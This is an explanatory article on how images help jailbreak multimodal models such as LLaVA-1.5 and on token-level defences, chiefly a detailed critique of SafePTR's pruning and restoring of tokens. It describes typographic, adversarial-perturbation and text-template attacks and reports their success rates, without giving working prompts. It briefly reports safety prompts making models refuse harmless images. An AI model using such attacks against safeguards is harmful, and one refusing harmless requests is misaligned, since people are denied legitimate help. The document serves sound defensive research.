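# Token-level jailbreak defences for multimodal models: pruning, restoring and reweighting harmful tokens

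## How images get past a language model's safety training

A multimodal model, also called an MLLM, VLM or LVLM, is a language model that also takes images as input. Developers usually build one by joining an image encoder to an existing language model, often one whose safety training has already taught it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer out of the model despite that training. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that images make jailbreaks easier, even when the model refuses the same request in plain text.

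Several defences from 2025 and 2026 act on tokens, the vectors a model turns its input into. They look for the few tokens that carry an attack and delete, weaken or replace them while the model runs. SafePTR, for example, deletes suspect tokens in a few layers and then restores what it classifies as harmless. Whether such defences can work depends on how the model processes an image.

### From pixels to an answer

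LLaVA-1.5 is a common test model in this field. It uses a small network to connect an image encoder, CLIP, to the language model Vicuna (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a street and asks what colour the bus is.

The encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. It divides the photograph into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 squares, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes one vector for each square. *X-LLaVA* (2024) represents the result as a table of 576 rows and 1,024 columns. Vicuna's word vectors have a different length, so the connecting network, or projector, converts each row to that length (5,120 numbers in the larger, 13-billion-parameter version). The original LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), did this with a single matrix multiplication; LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers. The resulting 576 vectors are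 the visual tokens.

The question about the bus goes through fewer steps than the picture. The model splits it into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how LLaVA places the visual tokens before the instruction, so the language model receives a single sequence. The model then processes the picture and the words in the same way. When the question is short, most of the tokens come from the picture.

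The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Each layer rewrites every vector in the sequence, and the vector that represents a token at a given layer is its hidden state there. Most of the exchange between tokens happens through attention. Each token's hidden state yields a query, a key and a value. A token with query *q* gives token *i*, whose key is *k<sub>i</sub>*, the weight

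$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}$$

For each token, attention applies a softmax to the dot products of its query with the keys (leaving out a scaling constant), then adds up the values in proportion to the resulting weights. Because the weights always sum to one, deleting a token redistributes its weight among the remaining tokens and changes their influence. In a model like Vicuna, tokens attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens. The visual tokens come before the question, so the question's tokens can draw on the image, but the visual tokens cannot draw on the question.

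After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the end of the sequence into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it. It repeats this for each token of the answer about the bus. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, the model stores them at every layer in a key-value cache, which lets the two-hundredth word of an answer still draw on the picture. The cache also limits what deletion can do, because a defence that removes a visual token at the eighth layer cannot remove the information other tokens received from it in the first seven.

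### Why refusals weaken

LLaVA learns to use images in two stages. According to *From Pixels to Prompts*, developers first train the projector on captioned images, keeping the encoder and the language model fixed, and then train the combined system on questions and answers about images. Both stages aim to make the model describe and discuss pictures. The language model learned earlier, from text, to refuse harmful requests.

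The clearest evidence that the image itself makes models less safe comes from *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen et al., 2024). It tested five models on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful questions paired with harmless images that aren't needed to answer them. With the images, four of the five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without them, all five came close to 100%. The models could still refuse harmful questions after vision was added, but something about the presence of an image suppressed that ability.

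Not every image gets past a model's safety training. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) paired harmful questions with unrelated photographs and found that LLaVA-1.5 mostly refused or warned. Attacks succeeded about 5.1% of the time for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech. Relevant photographs raised these rates sharply. The low rates for unrelated photographs may still be compatible with Gou and colleagues' result, because their printed example pairs a harmless but relevant photograph of a skier with a question about hurting people with skis.

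There are several overlapping explanations of the mechanism. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) compared the last-layer hidden states of harmful and harmless questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two groups were separate when the questions came as text but overlapped when they came as writing in an image. In a third model, CogVLM, the groups overlapped in every format. Gong and colleagues conclude that training had aligned visual tokens with text in meaning but not in safety. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that, across open models, the further a model's image vectors lie from its text vectors, the more often it answers harmful prompts. This gap appears early, when the projector first learns from captions, and remains after later training.

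*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) traces part of the safety failure to a point deeper in the model. In experiments on Qwen2-VL, the representations of dangerous visual content were not close to the language model's representations of unsafe concepts, and any risk signal they carried faded from layer to layer, diluted by the many other visual features. Strengthening this signal in 0.5% to 1% of the visual tokens was enough for an effective defence.

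How well token-level defences work should depend on which of these accounts is closest to the truth. Removing a handful of tokens should restore the refusal if those tokens carry the harm, but it should achieve much less if any relevant picture shifts the model's whole computation away from the text on which it learned to refuse.

The safety that images undermine can be weak to begin with. In the MM-SafetyBench results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average attack success rate across 13 scenarios rises from 41.0% with text alone to 72.1% with the most effective images. In the eight scenarios that concern outright harm, such as fraud or malware, the rate rises from about 11% to 56%. In the other five, which cover political, legal, financial and health questions, the model rarely refused even without an image, and the rate was already about 88%.

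Newer models refuse more often, but in a study of text models, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that strong built-in safety does not make a model robust against jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* found in May 2026 that safety training on text still fails to carry over to visual input.

### Kinds of attack

The simplest attack moves the harmful content from the text into the image, and it requires no access to the model's internals. A typographic attack writes the content in the image as visible words, while a related method uses an image generator to draw the subject. The accompanying text is innocuous and only asks the model to act on what the image shows. Gong and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on 50 questions, giving it the same words in different arrangements. The attack succeeded on 60% of the questions when all the words were in the text,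 and on 92% when the request was in the image and a neutral instruction was in the text. The image without the instruction succeeded on only 4%, so the attack needs both the harmful content and the prompt to act on it.

A perturbation attack does need such access, at least in its basic form, because the attacker computes how each pixel affects the model's output and adjusts the pixels step by step until the model complies. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) explains that images suit this better than text because they have very many pixel values that vary continuously, whereas text changes only in whole tokens. *Retention Score* (2024) summarises the earlier paper's finding that one image optimised on a small collection of derogatory sentences made a model obey harmful instructions well outside that collection. When Gong and colleagues ran this attack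 on MiniGPT-4, it succeeded on 30% of questions about illegal activity, 6% about hate speech and 10% about malware, compared with 82%, 38% and 86% for their own typographic method. They attribute the difference to the perturbation targeting a general corpus rather than the specific question.

In the remaining kind of attack, the image hardly matters. An attacker takes a text jailbreak that already works on language models, such as a role-play template or a persuasive rewording, and attaches an image to it. *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested such prompts on LLaVA-1.5-7B with blank images, random noise, ordinary photographs and generated pictures. The success rate stayed between 59.9% and 63.2% across all the image types. A defence that inspects only visual tokens would miss these attacks because the jailbreak is in the text.

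### How researchers measure attacks and defences

Three collections of attacks recur in this literature. The first is the image set that Gong and colleagues built for FigStep. It is also called SafeBench, a name it shares with a later, unrelated evaluation framework (*SafeBench*, 2024). MM-SafetyBench turns each of its 1,680 questions into three images: a generated picture, the key phrase displayed as text, and the two combined. JailBreakV-28K starts from 2,000 harmful queries, selects 5,000 text jailbreaks that work well on language models, and pairs each with four types of image. It also includes 8,000 image attacks in the style of the other two benchmarks.

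| Benchmark | Size | Judge | Success rate on undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep (SafeBench) | 500 questions, 10 topics | Human reviewers; success in any of five tries counts | 84.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 5,040 image-text pairs, 13 scenarios | GPT-4 | 72.1% (combined images) |
| JailBreakV-28K | 28,000 image-text pairs, 16 safety policies | Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 46.8% (all attacks) |

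The figures in the last column are attack success rates (ASR). For a set *D* of attack inputs, each with an image *I* and a text *x*, the definition in Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *SafePTR*, amounts to

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(I,x)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the judge calls the answer to } (I,x) \text{ harmful}\big]$$

so that lower is safer. The formula is simple, but everything depends on the judge. On FigStep-style images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 84.0% in Gong and colleagues' own tests and 8.35% in those of Luo and colleagues, while the results in *MMJ-Bench* (2024) imply 50.5% for undefended LLaVA-1.5. Luo and colleagues used different questions, and Gong and colleagues allowed five tries. The extra tries probably explain little, though, since the 13B model already reached 82% on the first. That leaves the questions and the judge. Rates from different papers are therefore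 hard to compare, and a defence's gain means something only against a baseline that the same people measured in the same way.

The definition of harmful also varies. On legal, financial and health questions, MM-SafetyBench counts even ordinary advice as a successful attack unless the model disclaims professional competence and adds a warning. Gou and colleagues dropped five of the benchmark's 13 scenarios from their main results because even text-only models did badly on them.

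A model can also have a low ASR because it fails to understand the input. Liu and colleagues noticed that some models gave "safe" answers because they had misread the image or missed the point of the question, and proposed counting refusals separately. Some later papers report a refuse-to-answer rate (RAR), the share of answers that contain a refusal phrase. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) criticise the older benchmarks for relying on one-dimensional metrics. They grade the reliability of the response, the actual exposure to risk and the quality of the defensive behaviour.

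To check that a defence leaves ordinary abilities intact, researchers mostly run MME and MM-Vet. MME has 2,374 questions with fixed answer options, and its perception part asks yes-or-no questions about what an image shows. MM-Vet has 218 open questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers. Liu and colleagues report that the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 scores 1510.7 on MME and 31.1 on MM-Vet. One point on MM-Vet corresponds to about two answers, so small differences deserve little weight. Neither test was designed to measure over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

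### Earlier defences and their weaknesses

Chen and colleagues sort the defences that preceded token-level methods into image-to-text translation, safe prompting and safety tuning, and find fault with each.

ECSO, the method in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, belongs to the translation family and follows from the VLSafe experiment. The model first answers as usual, then judges whether its own answer is harmful. In a test on 1,000 answers, LLaVA-1.5-7B judged correctly more than 95% of the time. If the model judges the answer harmless, the user gets it. If not, the model captions the image with the user's question in view, then answers again using the caption instead of the image. On MM-SafetyBench's combined images, this raised the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B by 37.6 percentage points. Part of the gain probably comes from the final prompt's instruction to be harmless and ethical,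 rather than from removing the image. Gou and colleagues use this instruction to explain why ECSO did better than the plain text-only condition. Chen and colleagues object that ECSO relies on the language model's own safeguards, which a good text jailbreak already defeats, and *DefenSee* (2025) makes the same objection.

A safety prompt requires even fewer resources. Liu and colleagues found that one sentence asking the model to refuse harmful questions cut the attack success rate (ASR) of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 77.3% to 15.7% on a small version of MM-SafetyBench. AdaShield extends this idea with a static and an adaptive prompt. The static prompt, which *JailDAM* (2025) reproduces, tells the model to check the image for signs of harmful activity, answer "I am sorry" if it finds any, and otherwise carry out the request. In the adaptive version, as *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding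 for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes it, a second language model uses a small set of harmful examples to rewrite this prompt into a pool of variants, and the defence picks the best match for each input. In *MMJ-Bench*, the static prompt lowered LLaVA-1.5's ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 27% to 1.5%, and the adaptive one lowered it to 0.6%.

Chen and colleagues object that such prompts make models overcautious, so that they treat a toy water gun as a real weapon. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) independently supports this concern, finding that models given a safety instruction often decline questions about an image that they answer correctly without the instruction. Suppressing the internal activity associated with refusal restored the correct answers, so the models had processed the image even when they refused. The objection that the prompts are static, however,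 applies to only one version of AdaShield. The adaptive version can skip the prompt when an input looks harmless, as *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) notes.

Safety tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on harmful images and proper refusals. Chen and colleagues criticise it for needing too much data and hardware, citing a method that used more than 1.2 million samples and 64 graphics processors, and for performing poorly on unfamiliar attacks. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) uses far less data, with only 2,000 training images in its VLGuard dataset. But it concedes that more sophisticated attacks might still get through, which supports the second criticism.

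These methods act on the input or the weights or, in ECSO's case, rerun the model. Token-level defences act on the hidden states, and some related methods act on the output as the model generates it.

### Pruning tokens and pruning weights

Token pruning, the main tool of the token-level defences, began as a way to save computing time. Many of the 576 visual tokens in a typical picture are redundant, and each one adds computation at every layer. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three approaches. Some methods score each visual token by its importance within the image and keep the highest-scoring ones. Others score tokens by their relevance to the user's question. Query-based compression condenses the whole picture into a few new vectors, using queries that the model learned in training. None of these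 methods changes the model's weights during use, and each new picture starts with its full set of tokens.

Weight pruning, unlike token pruning, removes parameters from the network to make the model smaller, so it affects every later input. It often damages safety as a side effect. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) repairs that damage by finding the attention heads that contribute most to safety and restoring selected neurons inside them. In a token-level defence, "restoring" instead means putting back parts of a single input.

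## How SafePTR prunes and restores tokens

SafePTR, short for Safe Prune-then-Restore, deletes suspect tokens while an input passes through two layers of the model, then restores the full sequence for the later layers. Chen and colleagues posted the method in July 2025 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference later that year. They based it on measurements of where in the model an attack takes effect, how the hidden states of unsafe inputs differ from those of safe ones, and which tokens account for the difference. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B and DeepSeek-VL2, using attack images from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench.

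### Where an attack takes hold

To find which layers matter for an attack's success, Chen and colleagues removed the hidden states of the attacking input from a window of two or four consecutive layers. They slid the window along the model and measured the attack success rate (ASR) at each position. In FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, the attacking input is the image, so they removed the hidden states of the whole image.

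Removing the image from two to four early-middle layers cut the ASR from 67.3% to 4.2%. The layers that mattered most, called the vulnerable layers, were 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, and 4 and 5 in DeepSeek-VL2 (counting from 0). Removing the image from later layers helped much less. Chen and colleagues call the later layers "safety layers", on the view that they mostly combine the image with the text and refine the wording. The two ASR figures cover all three models together, but 67.3% matches none of the paper's averages for undefended models, so the figures are best read as a rough indication of the effect's size.

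The drop is striking because LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, and the model can still use the image in 30 of them if the image returns after the window, as the sliding design implies. The harmful request may pass from the image to the question's tokens mainly in layers 7 and 8. But removing the image from those layers may also leave the model unable to read it, so that it gives an irrelevant answer that the judge counts as harmless. The text of a FigStep prompt is innocuous without its image, so a model that cannot read the image should have an ASR near zero. Asking harmless questions about pictures while blanking the same two layers would help to tell these explanations apart.

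The test also gives no information about individual tokens, because it removes all 576 visual tokens at once. At most, it shows in which layers the image does its damage. SafePTR further assumes that removing a small selection of tokens in those layers will work nearly as well as removing all 576.

SafePTR requires no training, but each new model requires a repeat of this search, as the different result for DeepSeek-VL2 shows. A two-layer window has 31 possible positions in a 32-layer model, and each position needs a separate batch of attacks. Chen and colleagues used FigStep and MM-SafetyBench for both the search and the later evaluation, so the test data influenced the choice of layers.

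### How unsafe inputs differ from safe ones

Chen and colleagues next compared each attack input with a safety instruction, a short text that asks the model to answer safely. They took the instruction from AdaShield, the prompting defence, because it was known to make models safer. They measured how far apart the model's hidden states were for the instruction and each attack input, using both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

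Safe inputs clustered near the instruction, while unsafe ones were scattered further away. Chen and colleagues quantified this difference by measuring the distance between the centres of the two groups.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4-7B | DeepSeek-VL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable layers | 7 and 8 | 7 and 8 | 4 and 5 |
| Distance between safe and unsafe centres, FigStep | 0.14 | 0.02 | – |
| Distance between safe and unsafe centres, MM-SafetyBench | 0.11 | 0.13 | – |
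| Tokens above the deviation threshold, FigStep | 0.56% | 0.81% | 1.25% |
| Tokens above the deviation threshold, MM-SafetyBench | 0.62% | 0.93% | 1.66% |

On FigStep, the two centres almost coincide in MiniGPT-4, although the attack succeeds on about half of its questions against this model. If jailbreaks worked mainly through drift away from the safety instruction, one would expect a clearer gap. The distances between centres also do not show how much the groups overlap.

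Chen and colleagues label the vertical axis of their plot as cosine similarity and report that unsafe inputs shift towards the upper right. Taken literally, this would mean that unsafe inputs point in a direction more like that of the safety instruction. The axis probably shows cosine distance (one minus the similarity), because only that fits their argument.

Chen and colleagues caution that deviation does not by itself imply malicious intent. This caution is warranted because every input in the comparison comes from an attack collection. An ordinary holiday photograph might lie just as far from the instruction, since it has nothing to do with refusing harmful requests. They also call the safe group "defended". If that means they added a safety prompt to those inputs, the addition would itself explain some of the group's closeness to a safety prompt.

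### Which tokens deviate most

Chen and colleagues then applied the same idea to single tokens. Write *v<sub>i</sub>* for the hidden state of token *i* at some layer and *r* for the representation of the safety instruction at that layer. The token's deviation is

$$s_i = 1 - \cos(v_i, r) = 1 - \frac{v_i \cdot r}{\lVert v_i\rVert \, \lVert r\rVert}$$

and a token counts as harmful when its deviation exceeds a threshold α. Across the three models and two benchmarks, between 0.56% and 1.66% of tokens did so. From this comes the best-known claim about SafePTR: in the abstract, Chen and colleagues attribute unsafe behaviour to "less than 1%" of tokens in the early-middle layers. The table gives higher figures for DeepSeek-VL2.

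For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench, the share is 0.62%, which looks like about 4 of the 576 visual tokens. But the layer-by-layer breakdown gives a different picture. In layer 7, 6.5% of tokens exceed the threshold, and in layer 8, 13.4% do. Chen and colleagues add these two shares and divide by all 32 layers:

$$\frac{6.5\% + 13.4\%}{32} \approx 0.62\%$$

The 0.62% figure is an average over the whole model, including 30 layers that contribute zero. Within the vulnerable layers, the threshold marks about 37 visual tokens in layer 7 and about 77 in layer 8. If the FigStep figure of 0.56% comes from the same calculation, it corresponds to about 9% of tokens, or about 52, in each of the two layers. The attack may still be confined to a minority of tokens, but their share in the vulnerable layers is more than ten times the headline percentage.

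The zeros are odd. Each layer adds a change to the hidden states it receives, so one would expect deviation to rise and fall gradually. Here it is zero up to layer 6, reaches 13.4% of tokens by layer 8 and then returns to zero. Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that they computed the token distances within the most vulnerable layers. If they never measured the other layers, the zeros are placeholders, and dividing by 32 only lowers the result.

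In one example from MM-SafetyBench, the tokens with high deviation covered armed figures, smoke and terrain, which fits a violent scene. Several background tokens also scored high. Chen and colleagues suggest that inconspicuous regions can help weaken the model's safeguards. They also mention attention sinks, which are tokens that draw heavy attention whatever they depict. If some of the high-deviation tokens are sinks, "harmful" is a poor label for them, because sinks occur in harmless inputs too. Deleting them may also disturb how the model processes any image, and part of the protection could come from that disturbance.

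### Scoring and deleting tokens

SafePTR applies a procedure based on these measurements to every input, harmful or not. It first appends a safety instruction to the image and the user's question. The instruction is to answer "safely and accurately" and to reply "I am sorry" if the content is harmful. The layers before the vulnerable ones process the image, question and instruction as usual.

Because the instruction is part of the input, it can influence the answer directly, as any safety prompt can. A single sentence of this sort had a large effect on its own when Liu and colleagues added it to LLaVA-1.5-7B. Chen and colleagues' equations place the instruction after the image and the question, so by layer 7 its tokens have had seven layers to absorb information from both. The reference point for safety therefore changes with the input being judged. Safety-Aware Pruning, a later method from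 Wang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with SafePTR's, avoids this by computing a reference vector once and reusing it for every input.

At the first vulnerable layer, SafePTR ranks the tokens by their cosine similarity to the instruction and deletes the *K* least similar. Write *H* for the full set of hidden states, *I<sub>p</sub>* for the deleted positions and *Ĥ* for what remains. The step is then

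$$I_p = \{\text{the } K \text{ positions with the largest } s_i\}, \qquad \hat{H} = \{h_j \in H : j \notin I_p\}$$

This follows the prose description. The printed selection formula is looser, requiring only that the similarities of the deleted tokens add up to less than those of the kept tokens. When the similarities are positive and roughly equal, almost any 58 of the 576 tokens meet that condition, because the sum of 58 similarities is smaller than the sum of the other 518. The formula also compares each token with a single vector from the instruction, but doesn't specify how the instruction's many vectors become one. That vector could be one token's or an average, and the choice could change the ranking.

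Chen and colleagues delete a fixed share of visual tokens because they consider a universal threshold impractical, given that harmful content varies between inputs and safety training works better in some models than in others. They set *K* to 10%, or about 58 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens. That is close to the average number that the threshold marked in layers 7 and 8, and far more than the 4 implied by the 0.62% figure. In their ablation, removing only 2.5% left most attacks working. A fixed share cannot adapt to the risk of the input, as they acknowledge, so a harmless picture also loses about 58 tokens.

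SafePTR ranks the question's tokens separately and removes 10% of those too. Image and text vectors typically lie at different distances from a written instruction, so in a joint ranking nearly all the deleted tokens could come from one group. Ranking them separately ensures that the defence also acts on text jailbreaks. A short question loses one or two tokens, while a 400-token role-play template loses 40.

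The score measures resemblance to a particular sentence, which is only a proxy for harmlessness. A text jailbreak that forbids the model to apologise or mention safety shares much of its vocabulary with the safety instruction, so its tokens may score as quite safe. Wang and colleagues criticise SafePTR for measuring only deviation. They argue that a token contributes to a jailbreak only if it carries harmful meaning and also receives substantial attention.

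The equations apply the deletion in both vulnerable layers but don't specify whether the second ranks the tokens again. If both layers delete the same tokens, 58 visual tokens are missing throughout. If layer 8 deletes another 10% of the remaining 518, the total rises to about 110.

### A worked example with six tokens

Suppose an image of a pistol in someone's hand yields only six visual tokens, and the text asks how to make the object. The numbers below are invented. *K* is two tokens, a third of the image, because 10% of six is less than one. The attention columns show how one question token's attention divides among the visual tokens, leaving out the text.

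| Token, in order | Cosine with instruction | Deviation | Attention before deletion | Attention after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Lamp | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Barrel | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.40 | deleted |
| Grip | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.30 | deleted |
| Hand | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Table | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The image tokens for the barrel and the grip deviate most, so SafePTR deletes them on entry to layer 7. Before this, the question's token took 70% of its visual information from the weapon. Afterwards, it takes all of it from the wall, the lamp, the hand and the table, because the attention weights must still add up to one. For these two layers, the model processes the question without the weapon's image tokens.

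Some information from the barrel and the grip remains after they are deleted at layer 7. The hand, the table and every token of the question come later in the sequence, so they could take in information from both in layers 0 to 6. The image encoder had also mixed information between neighbouring squares before those layers.

The deletion also raises the average cosine of the visual tokens from about 0.22 to 0.27. This fits Chen and colleagues' description of pruning as moving the representation towards safety, but removing the lowest values always raises an average. The same would happen with a harmless image, so the increase is not evidence that the deleted tokens were harmful.

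The kitchen photograph also shows why SafePTR needs a second stage. If the two most deviant tokens show a loaf of bread and a plate, and the user asks what is for breakfast, SafePTR deletes the tokens needed for the answer. If it did not restore them, the model would have to rely on whatever information the other tokens had picked up in the first seven layers.

### Putting tokens back

In the restoration stage, the model runs the complete sequence through layers 7 and 8 in parallel with the pruned one. Before layer 9, SafePTR merges the two results into one sequence of the original length and order, handling the image and the question separately. The remaining layers run as usual. In a 32-layer model, running two layers twice adds about 6% to the computation needed to read the prompt, minus whatever the shorter sequence saves. This overhead is small, but it does not quite fit the statement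 that the method adds no computational overhead.

The merge determines whether the harmful content returns, and here the paper is ambiguous. Write *v̂<sub>i</sub>* for the state of token *i* in the pruned branch and *v<sub>i</sub>* for its state in the complete branch. The printed rule is

$$h_i = \begin{cases} \hat{v}_i & \text{if } i \in I_p \\ v_i & \text{if } i \notin I_p \end{cases}$$

In the pruning step, *I<sub>p</sub>* is the set of deleted positions, so the rule takes the deleted tokens from the pruned branch, which no longer contains them. In the example, SafePTR would have to take the tokens for the barrel and the grip from the branch that lacks them. The text before the formula describes the same assignment, so a simple misprint in the formula would not explain the contradiction.

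There are at least four ways to make sense of the rule. They differ in what layer 9 receives.

| Reading | Wall, lamp, hand and table | Barrel and grip |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | From the complete branch | From the pruned branch, which has no states for them unless the program keeps placeholders |
| Symbols exchanged | From the pruned branch | From the complete branch |
| Deleted tokens skip two layers | From the pruned branch | As they were before layer 7 |
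| Only benign tokens return | From the complete branch | Left out for good |

The printed version would be a weak defence. The kept tokens, including those of the question, would come from the branch in which they could attend to the barrel and the grip as usual, so they would enter layer 9 in the same states as without any defence. Only the deleted tenth of the positions and the safety instruction, which the merge rule does not cover, would differ.

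The most natural repair is to swap the symbols, because *I<sub>p</sub>* probably denotes the kept tokens in the merge rule, the opposite of its meaning in the pruning step. Chen and colleagues write the complement of *I<sub>p</sub>* as a list with *k* members, and *k* is their symbol for the number of tokens to prune. This reading also fits their description of the stage as "restoring previously pruned tokens".

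It means, however, that the harmful tokens come back in full. The barrel and the grip re-enter at layer 9, and the question can attend to them in all 23 remaining layers. The defence would then work only by keeping the other tokens from picking up information from them in layers 7 and 8. The breakfast question would benefit in the same way, since the bread and the plate return too. SafePTR would treat the weapon and the bread identically, so calling the stage "benign feature restoration" would be misleading.

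Letting the deleted tokens skip two layers has almost the same effect, except that they return in the state they had before layer 7. The labels "Skip Tokens", "Pruned Tokens" and "Restored Tokens" in the overview diagram suggest this design. It would need no parallel branch, which would fit the claim of no added computation but contradict the text, where Chen and colleagues explicitly describe one.

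Under the remaining reading, the barrel and grip tokens stay out for the rest of the run, and the model recovers only the detail that the other tokens lost in their absence. This comes closest to the stated aim of bringing back benign features "while avoiding harmful semantics". But it would leave gaps, whereas the merge rule fills every position, and the breakfast question would permanently lose its bread tokens. It would also let harmful information through, because in the complete branch the tokens for the hand, the table and the question can all attend to the weapon tokens during layers 7 and 8, and they would carry that information into layer 9.

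The equations cover a single pass over the prompt, but each new word of the answer also goes through layers 7 and 8 and uses the keys and values stored there. The equations don't specify which branch these come from. If the program stores those of the pruned branch, the answer cannot draw on the barrel and the grip in these two layers. If it stores those of the complete branch, the answer can draw on them at every layer, even though the question could not.

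Anyone who rebuilds SafePTR from the equations alone has to make these choices, and two versions that both seem to follow the equations could behave quite differently. Chen and colleagues report that their own version keeps ASR below 2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on each of their three attack collections. If that version swaps the symbols, as seems most likely, its safety depends on the restored tokens doing little harm in the later layers. The evidence that they do little harm is the sliding-window test, in which the image was probably also available again after the window. But that test removed every visual token from the vulnerable layers, whereas SafePTR leaves about 518 of the 576 in place.

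## What SafePTR's experiments show and leave unexplained

Chen and colleagues tested SafePTR on LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny. In the main tests, it deleted 10% of the tokens in the two vulnerable layers and then restored the sequence. The attacks came from FigStep, JailBreakV-28K and six of MM-SafetyBench's 13 scenarios: illegal activity, malware, pornography, hate speech, physical harm and fraud. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, and Llama Guard 3 for JailBreakV-28K. All the attacks were older than SafePTR, so none was designed to get around it.

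### Results against other defences

The table gives average attack success rates (ASR) in percent. AdaShield is the prompting defence described earlier, and Immune acts while the model writes its answer.

| Model | Benchmark | Undefended | AdaShield | Immune | SafePTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep | 51.0 | 13.0 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-SafetyBench | 52.3 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
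| LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailBreakV | 51.7 | 14.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | FigStep | 53.4 | 30.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | MM-SafetyBench | 44.7 | 41.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | JailBreakV | 58.3 | 63.4 | 18.3 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | FigStep | 54.4 | 51.8 | – | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | MM-SafetyBench | 59.4 | 57.7 | – | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | JailBreakV | 72.7 | 14.4 | – | 2.5 |

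SafePTR has the lowest average in every row. On FigStep, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 255 of the 500 questions without a defence and to 8 with SafePTR. The averages understate the change, because three of FigStep's ten topics (legal, financial and health advice) produced almost no harmful answers even without a defence. On the other seven, the rate fell from 71.7% to 2.3%.

The JailBreakV results are the most persuasive. Unlike FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, JailBreakV was not used to choose the vulnerable layers or the 10% share, and its attacks differ in placing the jailbreak in the text. The rates still fell about as far as on the other two benchmarks.

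SafePTR performs worst on MiniGPT-4, possibly because of how that model encodes images. MiniGPT-4 condenses each picture into 32 tokens, so pruning 10% removes only three, and each token can mix information from the whole picture. Pruning them is therefore much less precise than removing the tokens that cover a weapon in LLaVA's grid of 576.

The comparison with Immune is less reliable than it appears in the table. FigStep has 50 questions per topic, so each answer changes a topic's rate by two percentage points. The topic rates for the undefended model, AdaShield and SafePTR are all even whole numbers, but those for Immune are not. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Immune has 28.21% for illegal activity and 6.30% for malware, neither of which is possible with 50 questions. The rates for CoCA, another defence that acts during writing, have the same problem. CoCA also has a 44% attack success rate on legal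 advice, where the undefended model has zero. The Immune and CoCA figures probably come from different questions, a different judging standard, or both, although Chen and colleagues describe the test set as unified and the metrics as consistent.

A summary row in the efficiency comparison adds to the doubt. It lists SafePTR's average ASR as 1.29%, which matches its mean over the three benchmarks on LLaVA-1.5-7B. But it lists 24.63% for AdaShield and 11.51% for Immune, while the same calculation from the detailed results gives 13.2% and 3.3%.

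AdaShield also did better in the MMJ-Bench evaluation, where it cut LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench to 1.5% or less, compared with 12.3% in SafePTR's experiments, although the undefended rate was also lower in MMJ-Bench. SafePTR's advantage over the undefended models is too large for such discrepancies to explain, but its lead over the best alternatives is much less certain.

### How many tokens have to go

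Chen and colleagues varied *K*, the share of tokens that SafePTR deletes, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The second column gives each share as a number of visual tokens, and the last two give scores on MM-Vet and MME, the tests of ordinary ability.

| *K* | Visual tokens deleted | FigStep ASR (%) | MM-SafetyBench ASR (%) | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 51.0 | 52.3 | 30.3 | 1503.6 |
| 2.5% | 14 | 39.4 | 43.6 | 32.1 | 1510.9 |
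| 5% | 29 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 31.8 | 1523.9 |
| 10% | 58 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 32.3 | 1538.1 |
| 40% | 230 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.1 | 1401.8 |
| 80% | 461 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 1317.9 |

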